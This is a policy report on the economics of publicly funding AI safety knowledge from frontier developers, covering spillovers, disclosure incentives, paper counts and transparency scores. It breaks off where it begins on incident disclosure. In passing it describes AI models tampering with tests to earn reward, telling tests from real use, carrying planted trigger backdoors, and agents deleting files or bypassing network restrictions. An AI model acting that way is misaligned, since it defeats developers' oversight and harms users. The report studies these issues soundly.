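# Public Funding for Safety Knowledge from Frontier AI Training

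## What developers learn from training runs, and why economists care who learns it

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train today's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They are usually called frontier developers. While building and testing a model, they learn what harm it could help someone do, how it misbehaves, which safeguards hold, what goes wrong in use and which remedies work. In this report, "safety knowledge" means all of these findings.

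Public funding for safety knowledge means that a government pays a developer, or researchers who work with one, to produce more of it or to release what already exists. The decision is awkward because the companies best placed to do the work are private, compete with each other, and would do some of it anyway. The case for paying them draws on an older argument about research in general. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Academies' study of government support for computing research, presents that argument as a general presumption that markets, without government support, put too few resources into scientific and technological knowledge. It also acknowledges serious theoretical objections to public support. Whether the presumption fits frontier AI depends first on what developers learn and when they learn it.

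### From small test runs to daily use

A training run is the computation that produces a model. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the model a vast amount of text and other data and adjusts its parameters (the billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour) until it predicts well what comes next. Much of the next stage, post-training, is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens behaviour that scored highly. The developer then tests the model, uses it internally and releases it to customers, though these steps overlap in practice.

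A developer first learns how performance changes with scale. Before a large run, it trains a series of smaller models, plots their performance against size and computing power, and extends the line. Anyone with moderate resources can plot the lower part of this curve, but only the frontier run shows whether the extrapolation held. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that more computing power in initial training was still improving models, but that a growing share of the gains came from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. This makes forecasting harder for outsiders, since a curve based on initial training alone will miss part of the improvement. The trend matters for safety because test results go out of date. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketched the evidence a developer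 might assemble to argue that a system is safe enough for a given use, including a forecast of later capability gains alongside test results. The sketch leaves a margin for a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software.

Developers also use dangerous-capability evaluations to learn whether a model can give serious help with severe harm, or carry it out. For instance, they check whether it can guide a beginner through steps towards a biological weapon. There is no real substitute for testing the frontier model itself, because a smaller model's failure is little evidence that the larger one would fail. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing such weapons. The tests had not shown that the models could give this help, but developers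 still had to act on the results.

Reinforcement learning produces another kind of knowledge. It trains a model on a score that only approximates what the developer wants, so it can strengthen behaviour that earns the score in the wrong way. For example, a coding model rewarded when its program passes a set of checks may learn to tamper with the checks. The developer can follow this as it develops, in logs and in copies of the model saved during the run, whereas an outsider usually sees only the finished product. According to Bengio and colleagues, by early 2026 it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. That observation concerns models under test, and finding out which stage of training produced the behaviour would require going back through the saved copies.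 Researchers can study the mechanism in small models, often by planting the bad behaviour on purpose, but only a frontier run can show whether it arises unplanted in the largest systems, and how early.

Red-teamers (testers who try to make a system misbehave) attack safeguards before release, and real users attack them afterwards. Many attack methods can be developed on a small open model, but testing whether they defeat one company's mix of trained refusals, filters and account monitoring requires the deployed system. Security analyses by AI companies, cited by Bengio and colleagues, indicate that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyber operations. Those users got at least some requests past any safeguards in place. The company that runs the model holds the logs and normally sees the pattern of misuse first.

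Developers also learn from incidents inside the company. Staff may use a new model before customers do, and may give it wider permissions. If an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, deletes files nobody asked it to touch or gets around a restriction on the company's network, engineers find the traces. Outsiders hear of it if the company tells them or if the effects reach someone else's computers. A smaller model can help reconstruct such an event later, but it cannot reveal that the event took place. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this sort of knowledge in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He observed that information arises from research but also "in the daily course of economic life as a by-product", and that a business automatically picks up what others could get only with special effort.

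Last, a developer learns which remedies work. Small models are most useful here. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025), which argues for compulsory release of small versions of frontier models, collects the evidence. In one experiment, researchers planted a hidden behaviour, switched on by a trigger, in a model with half a billion parameters. They then found a steering vector, a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity, that almost eliminated the behaviour. A small network translated the vector for use in models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, where the trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to under 5%. In a second experiment, researchers moved seven steering directions from models of 1 or 3 billion parameters into one of 8 billion, where they worked as well as directions found in the larger model. Each experiment used less than $80 of computing time.

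These results are good for such inexpensive experiments, but they stop at 8 billion parameters. Upadhyay and colleagues expect the same to hold at 70 or even 700 billion, citing evidence that models of different sizes represent words in similar ways. That evidence is encouraging, but it doesn't test whether the results hold at those sizes. The researchers work at a company, Martian, and are arguing for a policy. For now, small models seem to be an inexpensive way to find a remedy, which somebody with a frontier model then has to confirm.

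### Why knowledge is hard to buy and sell

Economists call knowledge non-rival because one person's use leaves no less for others. The National Academies Press volume on computing research quotes Thomas Jefferson's comparison with a candle, which can light a neighbour's taper without growing dimmer. A good is non-excludable if its owner cannot easily keep others from using it, as with a street lamp that lights the pavement for people who never paid towards it. A public good is both non-rival and non-excludable. A secret family recipe is non-rival but excludable, and so is much safety knowledge at first.

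A spillover is a benefit or harm that reaches people who neither made nor paid for its cause. Smoke from a neighbour's bonfire is a harmful spillover, and what farmers in a valley learn by watching one of them try a new seed is a beneficial one. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for public support of research and development* (1998) describes the same effect in industry, where one firm's research produces a better product or process and other firms "free-ride" on it. Appropriability is the share of a finding's value that its producer can keep. Suppose the seed trial costs the farmer 20, earns the farmer 10 and is worth 100 to the valley as a whole. Appropriability is then 10%. The farmer will not run the trial because it would lose 10, even though the valley as a whole would gain 80 after costs.

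Richard Nelson, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to science in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959). Society does best if it spends on research until the last dollar brings just a dollar of benefit to everyone combined. A firm counts only its own benefit, so it stops sooner. The shortfall is greatest in basic research, which aims at understanding rather than a product, because its results turn up in unexpected places. Nelson's example was Louis Pasteur, who had accidentally given some chickens a weak strain of cholera. They fell ill and recovered. Not wanting to waste them, he later gave them a fresh culture that should have killed them. They stayed healthy, and he changed the direction of his research to find out why. No firm could have budgeted for that change. Delay and risk also discourage firms from funding research.

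Nelson reasoned that, under three assumptions, the fact that companies do some basic research is evidence that society should spend more on it. The assumptions are that basic research is the same wherever it takes place, that a public laboratory costs no more at the margin than a private one, and that private laboratories stop where the extra revenue equals the extra cost. A company's last dollar of research then already pays for itself privately, and the benefit to everyone else comes on top. Applied to AI, this reasoning would make a developer's existing safety work an argument for public funding rather than against it. But Nelson knew that the first assumption is false, and he did not consider the argument airtight. It also assumes that public money adds to the company's spending rather than replacing it.

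Arrow gave three reasons why a market underinvests in research. Research is risky, and nobody will insure it, because insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. The producer can capture only part of the benefit. And information has increasing returns in use, because a finding costs the same to produce whether one factory applies it or a thousand. Property rights help only a little. If tests show that some metal resists heat, a patent holder might be able to charge users of that metal, but could hardly charge a rival who learns of the result and tests related metals. Using a finding tends to reveal it, and staff who change employers carry it with them.

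Selling the information openly fails too. A buyer cannot tell what it is worth until he has it, and by then he has no need to pay. The first buyer can also copy it and undercut the seller.

Arrow also argued that research is underused once it has been done, which applies just as directly to a company with unpublished test results. Passing on a finding costs almost nothing, so the best outcome is for everyone to use it free. A firm that makes its living from its findings must charge for them or keep them secret, and either way some people who would have benefited go without. The more successfully the firm captures the value of its findings, the more they are underused. Nelson had already recognized that forcing firms to share would reduce this waste but also weaken their motive to produce more knowledge.

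Nelson and Arrow differed on market structure. Nelson thought that a company with many lines of business, or a secure hold on its market, is better able to profit from surprising results, and a developer of general-purpose models looks like such a company. Arrow showed that a monopolist has less reason to invent. Suppose an invention modestly reduces the cost of a unit from c to c′. An inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry can charge up to c − c′ per unit and so earn (c − c′) × X, where X is the industry's output. A monopolist with the same invention gains less than c − c′ multiplied by its own output, which is smaller than X because it restricts production to keep the price up. If the saving is large, the monopolist's incentive is smaller than the licensing inventor's by the full profit it was already making. Arrow allowed one exception, that a monopolist may keep more of the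 value of what it finds. A market with a few rival AI developers is not clearly a monopoly or a competitive industry, so the number of developers alone does not determine how much research they will do.

Arrow concluded that government, or another body not guided by profit and loss, would have to finance research if society was to get the right amount. Nobody knows that amount in advance, and the best he could suggest was to adjust funding based on past rates of return. A contract that refunds a firm's costs and adds a fee removes the firm's risk, but also much of its reason to spend carefully. He noted that firms hoping for another contract still have some reason to do so.

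Nelson later thought that both papers relied too heavily on the idea of market failure. In Nelson (2006), *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, he writes that saying markets do badly what universities do explains little about universities. He still believed that basic research generally belongs in universities and public laboratories, because they are more used to making their findings fully public. His own example, though, comes from a company laboratory. At Bell Laboratories, William Shockley's team built an amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted, and trying to explain it led Shockley to new theory and a Nobel Prize. Frontier training is somewhat similar, so a government that funds only universities may be paying people who never see the results that need explaining.

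### How large the gap is for research in general

The standard estimates of spillovers from research and development (R&D) come from *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013), which found that the social return to R&D in US firms is at least twice the private return. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) repeated the analysis with data up to 2015.

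A rival's research both gives a firm ideas and takes away its customers, and the two effects are hard to separate. To do so, the economists measured how close firms were in two ways, by how much their patents overlapped in technical class and by how much their sales overlapped in industry. Intel and a maker of medical scanners might be close on the first measure and far apart on the second. For each firm, the economists added up all other firms' accumulated R&D, weighted by closeness on each measure, and estimated how the two totals relate to the firm's market value, patents, productivity and own R&D. Firms may all spend more when a technology looks promising, which would make ideas appear to spread when they do not. To check for this, the economists used changes in state and federal tax incentives, which alter the cost of R&D for reasons unconnected with a technology's prospects.

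| | Bloom and colleagues | Lucking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 705 | 1,985 |
| Social return to an extra dollar of R&D | 55.0% | 57.7% |
| Private return | 20.7% | 13.6% |
| Social divided by private | 2.7 | 4.2 |

In the newer data, the typical firm sells $2.345 a year for each dollar in its accumulated stock of R&D. Its output rises by 0.015% when its own stock rises by 1%, and by 0.231% when the stock of its technological neighbours rises by 1%. The social return to R&D is therefore 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231), or 57.7%. The private return excludes the neighbours' gain but includes half of the measured loss to product rivals, because the firm wins that business, so it is 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.043), or 13.6%. By this calculation, about three-quarters of the private return is business taken from competitors, and nearly all of the social return goes to other firms.

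The direction of the result is more reliable than the exact ratio. The formulas assume that all firms are alike in size and in their links with one another, and Lucking and colleagues call the calculation back-of-the-envelope. When they applied the tax check, the benefit of neighbours' research to a firm's market value fell by two-thirds, but the benefit to productivity, which the social return depends on, held up. The journal version, *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (2019), keeps the ratio of about four to one.

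These figures are for R&D in general, from drugs to disk drives, not for safety research in particular. The newer sample includes only publicly listed firms that applied for a patent between 1970 and 2006, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic. The economists also measured the gain as output. If one developer's published finding stopped another from releasing a model that would have helped somebody build a weapon, the estimates would record no benefit, because nobody's sales would rise.

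## Sorting safety knowledge by who gains from it

Safety knowledge is too mixed for any single spillover estimate to cover it. A forecast of the next model's performance mainly helps the company that is about to train it. A record of an AI agent deleting files could help every company that runs agents, but the developer may not want anyone to see it. Before paying for a piece of knowledge, a funder can ask four questions about it:

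- Does one person's use leave less for others?
- Can the developer keep it secret?
- How much of its value does the developer keep?
- Does it also help build stronger models?

### Access and secrecy

Rivalry and excludability sort goods into four kinds. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, March 2025) gives an example of each. An oil reserve is a private good, because burning the oil uses it up and a fence can keep others out. Ocean fish are a common good, which anyone can catch until none are left. An academic journal is a club good, because subscribers can all read the same article but others cannot get access. A stable climate is a public good. On this scheme, an unpublished safety finding is a club good with one member, and publishing it makes it a public good.

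Blomquist and colleagues distinguish safety itself from the things that produce it. Safe AI systems benefit people even in countries with no AI developers, and nobody can exclude them from that benefit. The computing power, money and specialists that safety research needs are rival and excludable. Companies can restrict the findings for a time, but Blomquist and colleagues expect most of them to influence the whole field eventually, because AI researchers have traditionally shared papers and code. That may be optimistic, since companies can stop sharing.

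Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, are harder to restrict. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that once a benchmark becomes a public standard, regulators, business customers and the public all benefit from it without paying. Private companies therefore build too few. The cost also rises as models improve, because test writers must keep replacing tasks that no longer separate strong models from weak ones. But if developers train on the published questions, the scores stop meaning much to anyone, so heavy use can make a benchmark less useful to others.

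Some knowledge is tacit and never gets written down. An engineer who has watched many training runs may recognize that a strange score comes from a fault in the test software, but may be unable to explain how she knows. This knowledge is rival because she cannot work for a developer and a government laboratory at the same time. Blomquist and colleagues make a similar point about the expertise needed to implement safety practices, which is concentrated in a few institutions and regions.

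Staff take tacit knowledge with them when they leave a company. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, counts such knowledge among the main assets of AI start-ups and notes that California, where much of the industry works, does not enforce non-compete clauses. But departing engineers will often go to another company that can match their salary, so rivals may learn a good deal from them while regulators and universities learn little. A grant that requires only a published paper won't change this.

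### How much of the value the developer keeps

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, argues in detail that developers do too little safety research. (He states that his employer did not fund the study.) Part of his argument is the general one that Nelson and Arrow made. Safety research mostly produces intangible assets, such as algorithms, and economists find that these spill over to other companies more often than other assets do.

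He adds that the cost is largely fixed and comes before any sales. Suppose a safety fix costs $10 million to develop and saves $1 for each customer served. A company with 20 million customers would develop it and come out $10 million ahead. If four companies split those customers equally and each had to develop its own fix, each would spend $10 million to save $5 million, so none would do it, even though one shared fix would save them $20 million in total.

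Trout acknowledges that not all safety research fits this description. Much of it refines established techniques, and companies do plenty of that. He expects the shortage in exploratory work, such as designing systems that are safe from the start or finding ways to control a model that nobody trusts. These fields are young. He dates the science of testing for dangerous capabilities to a January 2024 paper, which is slightly too late, since his footnotes cite one from 2023. Still, a field that young probably has basic discoveries left to make, and a company cannot easily keep their value to itself.

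Customers give developers little reason to work on preventing rare disasters. If a model invents facts, its users notice and may switch to a competitor, but almost no customer would notice a one-in-a-thousand chance of the model helping somebody cause a catastrophe. Unprofitable start-ups also have to grow fast to keep their investors, and falling behind a rival is a more immediate threat to them than an unlikely accident.

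Trout's evidence that developers neglect such risks is weaker than his reasoning. He cites press reports that companies rushed dangerous-capability evaluations or ran them after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on the control of future superhuman systems. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted more priority for safety research. When the question's examples included everyday problems such as biased AI, the same share wanted more priority, but fewer wanted "much more". Trout infers that severe risks are the neglected ones. But the survey measures only what researchers want, and none of this evidence shows that spillovers caused the shortfall.

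Competition can also lead companies to spend too much on safety. Trout reviews economic models in which this happens among companies with very similar products, because a safer product takes customers from rivals. Evidence from pollution control is also mixed. S. C. Farber and R. E. Martin found in 1986 that more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, but Daniel Simon and Jeffrey Prince contradicted that finding thirty years later.

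Trout concedes that safety is hard to separate from product quality. A company that stopped its chatbot inventing facts would have a large advantage over its competitors, so he expects companies to make "considerable safety investment" to prevent frequent accidents that cost customers money. A public grant for that work could easily pay for something a company had already budgeted for.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a formal model of this, with one AI provider and several competing business customers. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do. Each customer then bargains over its fee, adds its own safety training and competes for sales. Accidents cost the customer money. In Tsoy's example, a travel agency's chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. A safer AI model is worth more to the agency, so the provider can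 charge more for it even though the provider pays nothing for accidents.

The provider still tends to invest too little, because bargaining leaves it with only part of the gain. Take the case where customers pay a flat subscription and still do some safety training themselves. Tsoy's formulas then give

provider's investment ÷ best investment for the whole industry = φ^(1/(1 − ρ))

where φ is the provider's bargaining power, between 0 and 1, and ρ, also between 0 and 1, measures how well its safety data carry over to customers' tasks. If both are one-half, the provider invests about a quarter of the best amount.

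A subsidy to the provider makes the final product safer only when customers do no safety training of their own. Otherwise, customers cut back as the provider does more, and the total amount of safety training stays the same. The subsidy may still save money, because the provider's work serves all customers at once. Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks, so it supports Trout's concession about ordinary safety but cannot settle his claim about disasters.

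A funder can estimate how much of the value of safety research a developer keeps by asking who would suffer if the research never happened. If paying customers would, the developer probably keeps a lot of the value. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) points out that many harms from AI fall on people who are neither the developer nor its customers, such as the victims of fake intimate images. The product's price does not include the cost to them, so the developer has less reason to invest in preventing these harms. It has even less reason when the harm is also delayed or hard to trace.

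### Safety work that makes models stronger

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of safety research that also improved the product. People compare pairs of answers, and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. This can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and it also makes the model more useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) calls such performance gains "capability externalities". According to Trout, companies have refined RLHF extensively, and the method and its descendants remain central to frontier models.

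This overlap weakens the case for public money in two ways. A developer earns more from research that improves its product, so it is more likely to do that research without a grant. When the results spread, they may also help rivals build stronger models as well as safer ones, so some of the benefit to others may come with new risk.

Attempts to sort whole fields of research into those that raise capability and those that do not have not quite worked so far. Blomquist and colleagues list incident procedures, access controls and tools for detecting harmful content as clearly separable from capability, and reliability improvements and much alignment research as work that is not. Evaluation frameworks appear in both lists, depending on how much sophisticated AI reasoning they need. Blomquist and colleagues first cite interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as work that could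 enable riskier applications, and later as work that is credibly separable.

Bucknall and colleagues find similar variation within fields. A method for proving how much computing power a training run used probably does nothing for capability, whereas formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system meets a specification, might reveal properties of the system that its developers did not know about. General software for safety research could speed up other AI research, although the effect may be small because so much of that software already exists. Bucknall and colleagues were asking what rival states could safely share, but a funder faces the same difficulty and will have to judge individual projects.

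The table gives rough answers for the main kinds of safety knowledge. They are judgements, and a particular project may differ.

| Kind of knowledge | Does use leave less for others? | Can the developer keep it secret? | How much of the value does the developer keep? | Does it help build stronger models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from scaling up | No | Yes | Most, since they guide its next large investment | Yes |
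| Results of dangerous-capability evaluations | No | Yes | Little, where outsiders would suffer the harm | Usually not |
| Benchmarks and other test tools | Not until developers train on them | Only before publication | Little once public | Sometimes, as targets for training |
| How training produces unwanted behaviour | No | Yes | Much if customers notice the behaviour, little if it is rare | Often |
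| Which safeguards withstand attack | No | Partly, since outsiders can test a released model | Some | Rarely |
| Records of internal incidents | No | Yes, unless the effects reach outsiders | The lesson, and the benefit of avoiding embarrassment | Rarely |
| Remedies for everyday errors | No | For a time | Much | Yes |
| Remedies for rare, severe harm | No | For a time | Little | Depends on the method |
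| Tacit skill | Yes | Until staff leave | Much while they stay | Yes |

### Whether the public should pay for a public good

Calling safety a public good identifies who benefits from it, but not who should pay for it. Clean air is also a public good, but that is a weak argument for having taxpayers buy a factory's chimney filter. Blomquist and colleagues have a similar concern about AI. People now reasonably expect the leading developers and the states that host them to make AI safe, but those developers may feel less responsible if safety becomes everyone's job.

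They also worry that the label could discourage private investment, because companies would have to share their advances while still paying for them. Companies might also engage in "safety-washing", describing ordinary product research in the language of safety. The paper raises these as concerns to investigate and does not measure how often they occur. The concern about accountability seems strongest when a developer is testing its own model before selling it, since that testing is part of the cost of a safe product. It seems weaker for a method that any developer could use, because one company would be paying for something that benefits everyone.

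The paper also distinguishes goods by whose contribution matters. A breakthrough in formal verification is a "single best-shot" good, because one success could serve everyone, so it makes sense to concentrate money on the team most likely to succeed. Basic monitoring is a "weakest link" good, because better monitoring at the leading company does little to help if one country cannot detect unsafe development. Technical standards need contributions from many parties. Paying a frontier developer makes most sense for best-shot research, and only if others can use the result.

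### Research that nobody does and results that nobody sees

Two hypothetical projects, each costing $30 million, show why it matters what the money is for. In Project A, a developer would study a rare failure that might affect any large model. The findings would be worth $20 million each to the developer and its two rivals. The developer would lose $10 million by running the project, so it doesn't. The rivals are in the same position and would each rather wait for somebody else to pay, so the research goes undone, which economists call under-production.

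Project B makes a model's safeguards more reliable. It is worth $40 million to the developer, which runs it and makes $10 million. The developer would lose $15 million of its competitive lead if it published the results, so it keeps them private, which is an example of under-disclosure.

To decide whether a project like A is worth doing, economists use a condition that Paul Samuelson set out in 1954. With an ordinary good, such as a loaf of bread, each buyer compares the price with what the loaf is worth to him. With a public good everybody uses the same unit, so its value to society is the sum of what it is worth to each of them. Society should keep producing it until

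MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

where MB is the marginal benefit to each person, meaning the benefit from one more unit, and MC is the marginal cost, meaning the cost of that unit.

Suppose Project A consists of three rounds of testing at $10 million each. The first round is worth $9 million to each of the three companies, the second $7 million and the third $4 million. The companies together gain $27 million, $21 million and $12 million from these rounds, so each round is worth its cost. A fourth round would be worth $2 million to each company, or $6 million in total, so society should stop after three. The developer acting alone would not pay for even the first round, because its own gain would be only $9 million.

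A grant of slightly more than $10 million is enough to get Project A started. The three companies gain $60 million from $30 million of research, a net gain of $30 million. Taxes discourage some useful activity, and if that loss is 30 cents for each dollar raised, a $10 million grant reduces the net gain to $27 million. But the grant has to require publication. Otherwise the developer could keep the findings to itself, and society would have spent $30 million on research worth $20 million.

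A grant for Project B would be a windfall because the developer is already running it. The next table shows how many millions of dollars the developer would earn from B under different policies. The developer can always earn zero by not running the project.

| Policy | If it keeps the results private | If it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| None | +10 | −5 |
| Research grant of $10M, no conditions | +20 | +5 |
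| Payment of $15M for release | +10 | +10 |
| Duty to publish | Not allowed | −5 |
| Duty to publish, with a $5M grant | Not allowed | 0 |

The unconditional grant gives the developer money but leaves the results private. A payment for release gets them published once it exceeds $15 million. A duty to publish costs the government less, but a developer that knows about the duty in advance expects to lose $5 million and won't run the project, which replaces under-disclosure with under-production. Adding a grant of just over $5 million would prevent that. The problem is smaller if the work is already finished, or if the developer has to do it anyway before it can sell the model. Even then, a company that has had to publish one result may be less willing to start the next project.

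The developer loses the $15 million, but society may lose nothing. If customers move to a rival because it has become equally reliable, the rival gains the profit that the developer loses. If the companies cut their prices to compete, customers gain it instead. Either way, the money is a transfer. Such transfers are large in research generally, as the estimates by Lucking and colleagues showed. A national government may still count the money as a loss if the rival is foreign. Society does lose if publication makes companies less willing to do research in future, or if the findings help someone cause harm.

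Samuelson's condition also applies to releasing results that already exist. Suppose that checking and writing up Project B costs $1 million. Publication is then worthwhile for society if the benefits to other people total more than $1 million, not counting profit that merely moves from one company to another. If the government pays $15 million for the release, that payment isn't counted either, because it is a transfer from taxpayers to shareholders. But raising the money through taxes adds $4.5 million in costs at the same rate as before, so the benefits must exceed $5.5 million.

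Records of internal incidents look most like Project B, because the events have already happened and the company has already paid for them. Exploratory research on rare, severe harm looks more like Project A. Results of dangerous-capability evaluations could resemble either, depending on whether the developer would run the tests anyway.

A funder cannot easily tell an A from a B, because the difference depends on how much the research is worth to the developer. A company that wants a grant has good reason to understate that value so that a B looks like an A. One check is whether the company has already done similar work without a grant and kept the results private.

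## Finding out how much is withheld

Nobody outside the frontier developers knows how much safety knowledge they keep private. The share withheld is

share withheld = 1 − (findings released ÷ findings made)

and outsiders can count only the findings released. Suppose a developer publishes 20 safety papers in a year. If its staff completed 25 projects, it withheld a fifth of them. If they completed 200, it withheld 90%. The public record would look identical in both cases. Even an insider would struggle to state the total, because a finished study, the log of an incident and an engineer's hunch about a training run don't come in common units. Any percentage quoted for the industry is therefore a guess.

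Outsiders can look for signs of withholding by counting papers by subject, checking how complete the documents released with new models are, asking staff, and measuring the time between an incident and its disclosure.

### What companies publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six US universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. The researchers used a language model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety or reliability. Among these, the companies' most influential work was on alignment (making a model behave as intended) and on testing, mostly before release.

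To find out what companies publish about harm in daily use, the researchers searched titles and abstracts for words linked to eight subjects, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of all the companies' generative AI papers, not just their safety papers, matched. That is about 67 of 1,527, with each institution credited only for its share of a paper's authors. Six of the 67 covered behavioural subjects such as flattery and persuasion, and none dealt with addiction or relationships with chatbots. Only four papers in the whole collection addressed the moderation and filtering that deployed products rely on.

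The count cannot establish Strauss and colleagues' conclusion that companies severely neglect these risks, because it doesn't separate research nobody did from research nobody published. It also excludes system cards, the documents developers publish with a new model to describe its tests and risks. The universities have no product to protect, yet they reached only 6% on the same search, so commercial secrecy is probably not the whole explanation. But academics might publish more on these subjects if companies gave them data about how people use the products.

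The same researchers found some evidence that public AI research of all kinds declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. The number of safety papers did not fall similarly across the leading companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) counts papers that could plausibly help to prevent large-scale harm. For this count, the institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce such risks, extended a list that Zach Stein-Perlman had compiled up to July 2025.

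| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 31 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together published 34 such papers in 2024, 38 in 2025 and 20 in the first five months of 2026. At that rate they would publish 48 in the full year. The counts are small, the people compiling them changed partway through, and a minor paper counts as much as a major one. The share of safety research that the companies published could also have fallen while the count rose, if their safety teams grew faster than their output of papers.

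### What system cards and risk reports leave out

A company may publish a test result and still withhold what others need to check it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024, but the two averages are not comparable because the researchers had rewritten many of the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI.

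Scores also fell for companies that appeared in both editions. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The new indicators affect these changes too, so specific disclosures that stop are firmer evidence. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024, but none of them in 2025. Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into the index. Six companies, including Anthropic, did not supply the report used for scoring, so the researchers gathered the information themselves.

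Many of the indicators concern training data, computing power and how people use the models, which are only loosely connected to safety knowledge. The findings on evaluations are more useful. Companies tended to publish the results of capability and risk tests, but they often described their methods in too little detail for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so outsiders cannot tell how much the scores mean.

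The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies on information sharing, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a panel of seven reviewers. Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and the other six a D+ or worse. These grades are a poor measure of how much companies withhold because policy positions can affect them. The ten indicators include signing voluntary codes and endorsing an open letter that called for a ban on superintelligence.

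The facts the reviewers worked from are more informative. OpenAI had no written requirement to notify an outside body if tests put a model above the company's own threshold for unacceptable risk. Google DeepMind's framework sets an aim, but not a firm duty, to share information with governments when a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

Companies also redact the reports they do publish. Meta's framework allows it to remove trade secrets, giving a reason where doing so creates no undue risk. xAI's allows redactions to protect public safety, national security and intellectual property. Anthropic's policy of April 2026 requires an outside review of some redacted risk reports. The reviewer sees everything except what Anthropic has to remove to comply with the law or maintain its legal rights, and assesses whether the public redactions are justified. This comes close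 to measuring from outside how much is withheld. But the review is compulsory only if the model has passed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions remove information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important. Anthropic's leaders, its board or the trust that helps choose the board can decide whether the redactions meet that second condition.

Paper counts and redactions also don't measure what outsiders can learn from access to the models. A funder that counted only papers would misjudge DeepSeek badly, because it has none in the table but publishes copies of its models saved during training, which researchers can use to study when a behaviour first appears. Anthropic and OpenAI reserve deeper access for a few testing partners and usually offer other researchers about $1,000 of credit to use their ordinary models. Google DeepMind runs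 a research fund of $5 million to $15 million a year, and recipients may get access to its models.

### What staff have described

Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was not published. He described a large effort focused more on practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm and biological weapons, than on theoretical ones. An OpenAI researcher replied on a public forum that the company published most of its research on extreme risks, and that the unpublished work usually concerned practical ones. Both accounts could be right. Another former employee then reported resistance to publishing several projects, and the OpenAI researcher acknowledged that he might have been lucky.

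Other accounts are second-hand. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said privately that getting papers approved had become harder over several years, especially papers that identified a problem without offering a solution. In late 2023, a senior employee of Anthropic said the company's policy was to publish safety research, though not all of it, even when doing so hurt the company commercially. Another said much the same in 2025, adding that teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. The person who relayed these conversations considered parts of the overall picture speculative.

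The most specific report is about Google DeepMind. In April 2025, Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the Financial Times that the company had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues before publishing. Former staff said the company had grown especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rival products. Strauss and colleagues cite this report as a possible explanation for the steep fall in Google DeepMind's publications.

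These accounts describe conditions between 2023 and 2025, and a company can change its internal rules without telling anyone. The later paper counts are only a partial check. Google DeepMind had published seven safety papers by the end of May 2026, compared with nine in all of 2025, so the embargo has not stopped such papers. But an embargo only delays papers, so after the first six months they would appear at the normal rate and an annual count would show nothing unusual. It is also unclear how many safety papers count as "strategic". A funder should treat the account of the embargo as describing spring 2025 and ask the company what its rule is now.

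### How long incidents stay private

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 allow better measurements, because outsiders can put dates to them. Both involved OpenAI's agents.

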